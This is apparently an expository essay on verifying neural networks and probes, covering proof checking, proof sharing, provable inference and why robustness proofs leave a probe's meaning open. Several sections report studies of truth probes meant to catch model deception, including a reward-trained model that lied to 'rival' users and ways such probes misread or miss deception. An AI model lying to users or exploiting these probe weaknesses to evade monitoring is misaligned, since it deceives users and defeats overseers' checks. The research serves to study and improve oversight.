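For real-valued networks, the verifier Marabou produces proofs that a separate program can check, as Yang and colleagues' system does for binarized networks. Each proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a unit into cases.

The earlier proof about the two-unit network, which split the second unit into an active and an inactive case, is a small tree of this kind. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof.

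The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, add that writing proofs takes a lot of memory and can force a verifier to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support. They propose proving the claim on a smaller network instead.

The method shrinks the network by removing units with similar ranges and replacing their effect on the next layer with an interval. Suppose two units have outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 and between 1.0 and 1.2, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution lies between 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. The smaller network replaces this contribution with an unknown number in that range.

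The complete proof shows that the claim holds for the smaller network and that every output of the original network is among the smaller one's possible outputs. If the verifier finds a counterexample for the smaller network that is not a counterexample for the original, it restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and had not yet implemented or evaluated it. The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers described requiring proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers as a longer-term goal.

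### What a proof is attached to

A checked proof applies only to a particular set of weights, threshold, preprocessing and layer, and small changes to any of these can matter a lot. For example, if an operator raises the threshold of the probe with w = (3, −4) from 0 to 2 to reduce false alarms, its certified radius at (1, 0) falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Khatri's probes, like many others, first *standardise* each entry of the activation by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If an engineer recalculates the averages and standard deviations on live data and an entry's standard deviation doubles, the entry's effective weight in the probe halves. A program that counts layers from 0 instead of 1 may read the wrong layer without an error message.

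A proof that a probe fires on every activation in a ball remains valid after we retrain the language model, because it doesn't depend on that model. But prompts that used to produce activations in the ball may now produce activations outside it. A proof that starts from a set of prompts depends on all the weights below the probe, so we generally have to redo it after any of them changes.

A verifier can save work by reusing part of a proof, a technique called *proof sharing*. It first proves that the layers after some intermediate layer give the right answer for every activation in a region, then stores that region as a *template*. For a new query, the verifier computes the range of activations at that intermediate layer. If the range lies entirely inside the template, the claim is proved and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

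*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small image classifiers, with 750,000 queries per network. The queries allowed arbitrary changes to a limited number of pixels. An existing method, which always places one template at each of two fixed layers, was up to 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification when many queries fitted the templates. When few did, it was up to 14% slower because failed comparisons took time.

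Whether a query fits a template depends partly on which ReLU units can change state. A template that covers many queries must include every unit that can change state in any of them, and too many such units make the bounds too loose to prove anything. Queries fitted more often at later layers, but a match there saves less work. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample queries on each image before choosing where to put templates or whether to use any. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method on average.

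These savings come from reusing a proof for new queries on the same network. Das and colleagues didn't test whether a proof survives retraining. In principle, a template remains valid if only the layers below it change, because its proof covers only the layers above. The verifier would still have to recompute the activations that each query produces.

### Proving which model replied

A user of a commercial model usually can't tell whether the provider is running the weights that someone verified. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, to address this. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, a kind of fingerprint, and attaches a proof to each reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter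 model. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

This is far larger than any network in the verification competition, but the claim is much easier to prove. FlashProve shows that a known computation on one input produced a certain reply, whereas a robustness proof has to cover every input in a domain. A model can pass FlashProve's check and still be easy to fool. FlashProve's proof would have to include a probe's calculation and threshold to cover the probe's alarm as well.

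In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that generating the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. FlashProve also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic instead of the ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports that researchers compared this version with 192 replies from floating-point runs, and none of the replies matched its top choice of token at every position. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol secure, but Help Net Security notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

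## What a robustness proof leaves open about meaning

Suppose an operator runs exactly the probe that a verifier checked, with the same weights, threshold and rounding. A robustness proof then guarantees that small changes to certain activations won't change the probe's answer. People who rely on a probe usually want more than this. They want four claims to be true:

1. The decision is stable, so small changes to the activation don't alter it.
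2. The label is correct in every case in the domain.
3. The probe reads the intended concept and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
4. The model uses what the probe reads, so its output depends on the same information.

A robustness proof establishes only the first.

### The four claims on the toy probe

The toy probe's score, h₁ + h₂ − h₃, is 0 when both inputs are off and 1 for the other three input combinations. With a threshold of 0.5, the score is always 0.5 away from the threshold, so the certified Euclidean radius is 0.5/√3, or about 0.29, at every activation the network can produce.

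Now suppose that whoever built the probe wanted to detect "exactly one input is on", and that the network's output is simply h₃:

| x₁ | x₂ | Probe fires? | Exactly one input on? | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | 1 |

Neither supposition affects the robustness proof. But the probe is wrong when both inputs are on, and the proof guarantees it stays wrong for every activation within 0.29 of (1, 1, 1). The weights (1, 1, −2), which the first section treated as a fault, are the right ones for this concept.

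The second and third claims are not equivalent when the domain is too small. If both inputs are never on together in the builder's data, "exactly one" and "at least one" give the same labels throughout that data, and both sets of weights are perfectly accurate. A proof of correctness over the other three input combinations would succeed for either probe, because only the missing combination can distinguish them.

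As for the fourth claim, the output is 0 in two of the three cases where the probe fires. This matters even for an accurate alarm, because the network doesn't need h₁ or h₂ to produce its output. Further training could set both to 0 without changing what the network does, and the probe would then never fire again.

### Accurate probes that respond to the wrong thing

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple reason why test accuracy can't establish the third claim. Let T be 1 when the intended concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 when a *nuisance*, another attribute that may accompany the concept, is present and 0 otherwise. The scores T and T + 0.8N both have a perfect AUROC. The second score is 0 or 0.8 for cases without the concept and 1 or 1.8 for cases with it, so every case with the concept still outscores every case without it. But at a threshold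 of 0.5, the second score raises a false alarm whenever the nuisance appears alone.

Klein tested how often this happens by training linear probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and measuring how much the probes' scores moved when an edit changed only the nuisance. In one experiment, the concept was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. The two agreed in 90% of the training examples. Among the Qwen probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between the two service classes. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, changing the person's gender moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations.

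The training data mattered more than how the two attributes occur together in ordinary text. In Amazon reviews, negations like "not" and "never" appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person references ("I", "my") are about equally common in both. Even so, when Klein correlated each attribute with sentiment to the same degree in training, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the sentiment probe's score by a median of 12% to 17% of the gap, against 5% to 6% for a negation. Training on balanced data removed most of the systematic effect, though individual food edits still shifted some service scores.

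Klein also tried choosing probes by their accuracy on cases where the concept and the nuisance disagree. For Qwen on restaurant reviews, this reduced the effect of a food edit from 69% of the gap to 54%, or to 34% when the candidates included probes built to ignore the nuisance. AUROC fell only slightly. But a developer can only do this for a nuisance they have thought of.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image classifier for 148 concepts, without showing any probe examples of its concept. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe and collected images without horses that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those images from other images without horses. Tested on the real concepts, these second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

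In one experiment, a second probe learned from a first probe's mistakes. The stated conclusion is that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the concept, as pasture accompanies horses. That may be so, but learning from those mistakes made the second probe partly copy the first, including whatever the first had learned about horses. The experiment is more convincing as a warning about accuracy. The certified radius can't show whether a probe detects the concept or something that accompanies it. Its formula contains only the score, the threshold and the weights, so a probe for pasture and a probe for horses can have the same radius.

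### A truth probe in a new context

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a case in which the intended concept and a competing one agree on every training example. A language model plays a game in which its instructions contain a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

A developer might train a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest. On those trials, the true bit is always the answer the game prescribes, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would receive identical labels and be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

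Reward training produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied on every rival trial. At its final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. Reversing the first probe's sign would correct its ranking of rival trials but also reverse its ranking of ally trials.

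Ally trials can't show how a probe will behave on rival trials. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt's ally trials with one trained on ally trials from a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. A verifier could certify a ball around an ally activation for either probe, and the two certificates would look similar.

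The main weakness of the experiment is that the instructions state the bit, so the successful probe may just detect a copy of it. In a harder version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, a probe trained on both roles was no better than chance up to layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But when Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated bits to inferred bits without retraining, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model. A probe that detects the truth in both roles may therefore fail to detect it in a different task.

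### What the model uses

The toy network's output did not depend on two of the three numbers its probe read. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in a probe on Gemma-2-9B. That probe separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the model is instructed to answer deceptively.

They used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into features, and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature lined up with the probe's weights. The other measured how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that feature. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both, although chance alone would have produced fewer than one. They then removed different parts of the activation and counted how often the model's answer changed:

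| Part removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The first row means that the model uses some of what this probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues refute the common assumption that a model relies on the features most aligned with a probe. When they also accounted for how strongly each feature fires, 16 features were enough to change 17.6% of answers.

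The difference between the two kinds of feature was smaller when features were chosen on half the data and tested on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. Removing shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main results cover one layer of one model.

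The contrast between reading and use is sharper in Jayabahu's game, where the direction from the better truth probe had less effect on the model's answers. Jayabahu added different amounts of a direction to the activations of an instructed Gemma model, rather than removing one, and recorded how often the model told rivals the truth when the secret bit was 1. With the direction from the better probe, which was trained on both roles, this share ranged only from 37% to 52%. With the direction from the ally-only probe, it ranged from 16% to 93%. These interventions push every answer the same way, so the shifts may reflect a bias towards answering "1" more than any use of the truth.

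An intervention is good evidence only if it changes the intended concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) proposes two measures. *Completeness* is how fully an intervention changes the concept it targets, and *selectivity* is how little it disturbs other concepts. The paper combines these scores, C and S, into a reliability score, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

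They tested interventions on BERT, an older language model, with sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). These are three of the results for the final layer:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
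| AlterRep | pushes the activation to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | takes a gradient step against a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases directions that separate the two values | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Erasing a concept worked worst. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because every subject in English is singular or plural, so an activation with number erased corresponds to no input. Tiwari and colleagues also removed information in their experiments, so they may have missed some of the model's reliance on it.

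The measures rely on further probes, which Canby and colleagues use to test whether a concept has changed. If those probes detect the wrong property, the scores are wrong too. To reduce this risk, they trained the probes on data in which the grammatical number of one noun was independent of the other's, much as Klein balanced the nuisance variable.

Canby and colleagues point out that Hewitt and Liang (2019) had used "selectivity" differently, to mean the gap between a probe's performance on a real property and on a nonsense one, known as a *control task*. If a probe learns the nonsense property just as easily, its success on the real one reveals little about the network. In the toy network this gap is zero, because a linear probe on h₁, h₂ and h₃ can reproduce all 16 ways of labeling the four inputs "yes" or "no". But control tasks can't separate two real properties that are correlated,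 such as a word's part of speech and its frequency. Barez and colleagues give this pair as an example of how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason.

### Testing the instruments first

The methods for investigating the third and fourth claims can also fail while still producing plausible numbers. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such cases from a research programme on how language models refuse requests.

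One method measures how much a direction overlaps with a set of "moral" directions, with a low value meant to suggest that the direction has little to do with morality. A low value was uninformative at the token where the model OLMo-3-7B decides whether to refuse. Known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 there, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. Activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions overlap considerably by chance.

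Another method divided the model's movement towards refusal among its components. The shares should have added up to 1 but came to 3.05, because the calculation left out a normalisation step. This result passed the original check, which rejected only totals below 0.90. Adding the missing step brought the total to 0.9999.

A third result depended on the layer tested. At layer 12, the asymmetry between pushing Llama towards refusing and pushing it away was −0.28, with a confidence interval that included zero. At layer 16 it was +0.82, which made Llama seem much easier to push towards refusing, but whether the model would refuse was already determined by that layer.

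The basic remedy is to test a method on cases with known answers before using it on an open question. The SAT ReLU benchmark provides such cases for verifiers. Reblitz-Richardson observed each failure in only one or two models, so it's unclear how common these failures are in others.

### Which gaps a better specification can close

A user can close some of these gaps by giving the verifier a more precise property to check. Correctness is provable in principle when the concept has a formal definition on the domain. Klein's negation attribute has one, because it depends only on whether a review contains a word from a fixed list. That makes "the probe fires exactly when the review contains a listed word" a precise property, unlike "the probe fires exactly when the reviewer is unhappy."

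*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, gives an example of this working well. The tool VeriFin compares financial claims with filed data and uses an SMT solver to check the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

The bit in the harder version of Jayabahu's game is also exactly defined. Suppose a prompt template takes two different whole numbers from 0 to 99, one of two directions of comparison and one of two roles for the user. A researcher could run all 39,600 possible prompts to find out whether a truth probe is always right within the template.

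A proof of correctness over a well-chosen domain also answers part of the third question. A probe that is right about the secret bit on ally and rival trials alike can't be reporting the prescribed answer. The specification can address a nuisance directly as well, with a claim about pairs of texts:

for every text x and every permitted edit x′ that changes only N, |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ ε

If the permitted edits come from a fixed list of substitutions, a program can generate every pair of original and edited texts for a finite set of texts. The robustness claim then covers only the nuisances named in the list, and someone still has to check that the substitutions don't change the concept.

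A proof can settle the fourth claim for small circuits. In the toy network, we can prove that the output stays the same whatever values we give h₁ and h₂. Somani's check that removing a connection causes errors was a proof of this kind. Such proofs are difficult for a whole language model, again because of the amount of computation they need.

Nobody has a definition of "deceptive" or "harmful" that a program could apply to every case. "False" is an inadequate substitute for "deceptive", because honest mistakes are also false and true statements can deceive. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge the latter problem when they discuss an objection by Chan and colleagues that a logically sound claim can still mislead readers who read too much into it. One could instead use a second classifier to define "deceptive", much as Cheng and colleagues used a trained classifier to define a right-hand bend.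 The proof would then establish that the probe agrees with that classifier, even where the classifier is wrong.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Kekatos and colleagues classify formal guarantees by what the user receives and how it can fail. A proof can fail through "silent mistranslation", in which the reasoning is valid but addresses a different question from the one a person asked. They consider the resulting "confidently wrong certificate" worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

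The proof that the toy probe fires if and only if at least one input is on would be such a certificate for a user who wanted to detect when exactly one input is on. Unlike in the faulty encoding described earlier, every clause about the network is correct, so comparing the formula with the network's code wouldn't reveal the mistake.

A robustness certificate can also fail by covering the wrong set of changes. People who spread disinformation often paraphrase a text or present a genuine photograph as a picture of some other event. Kekatos and colleagues note that the second trick doesn't alter the photograph, so a guarantee about altered pixels is irrelevant to it. The trick changes the relation between the photograph and the claim it supposedly supports. Similarly, in Jayabahu's rival trials, the secret bit stays the same, but switching a single word between "ally" and "rival" reverses what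 the probe's score means.

### Whether tests avoid the problem

A defender of formal verification could reply that tests depend on labels too. If nobody can define deception, a tester can't be sure which answers are deceptive, and a badly labelled test set is as misleading as a bad specification. Klein's study shows how hard labelling can be. The two language models that screened the edits agreed only poorly to moderately, and both accepted just 41% of the restaurant edits. Further checks suggested that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits changed more than they should have or left the text broken.

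I think this reply is correct, but a tester only has to judge individual cases, while a verifier needs a rule that covers all of them in advance. People can often recognise a misleading answer without being able to define one. Some tests don't even need a label for the concept. With a nuisance edit, for example, the tester only has to judge that the original and edited reviews express the same opinion of the service, whatever that opinion is. If the probe's score changes a lot between them, the probe is responding to something other than that opinion.

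Tests in a new context provide the most evidence about what a probe reads when the candidate concepts predict different results there. Suppose we think a probe may read either the truth or the prescribed answer. Both concepts predict the same result on an ally trial, so no number of successes there would change the odds between them. On a rival trial, suppose a truth probe would be right 95% of the time and a prescribed-answer probe 5% of the time. One success then multiplies the odds in favour of truth by 19, and three independent successes multiply them by 6,859.

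However, the tester has to think of the right context and find labelled cases in it. Jayabahu notes that if nobody has yet caught a model deceiving, its developer may have no examples to test on. The developer could instruct the model to lie and use those answers instead, but a probe might respond differently to deception the model learned through training. Jayabahu compared instructed and reward-trained models that behaved alike and found the same probe readings at the answer position. The comparison used the same simple game, and Jayabahu doesn't claim the two kinds of deception are equivalent.
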